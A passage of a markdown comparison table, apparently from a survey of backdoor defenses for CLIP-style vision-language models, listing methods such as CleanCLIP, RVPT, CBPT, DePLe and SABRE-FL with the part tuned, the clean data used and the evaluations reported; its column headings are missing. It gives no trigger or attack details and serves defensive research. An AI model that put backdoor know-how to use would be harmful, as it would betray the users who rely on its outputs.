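|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | CleanCLIP, fine-tuning, FT-SAM | prompt | not stated | yes, on Caltech101 | yes, on Caltech101 |
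| Jindal and colleagues | CLIP-Inspector's repair | prompt | a small set, size not stated | no | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | RVPT | encoder | 16 per class | only as part of overall accuracy | for an unseen target only |
| Kong and colleagues | CBPT | encoder | 16 per class | no | no |
| Ufaq Khan and colleagues | DePLe | prompt | 32-shot experiments | no | no |
| Khan, Chandio and Anwar | SABRE-FL | prompt | none from the task | no | no |
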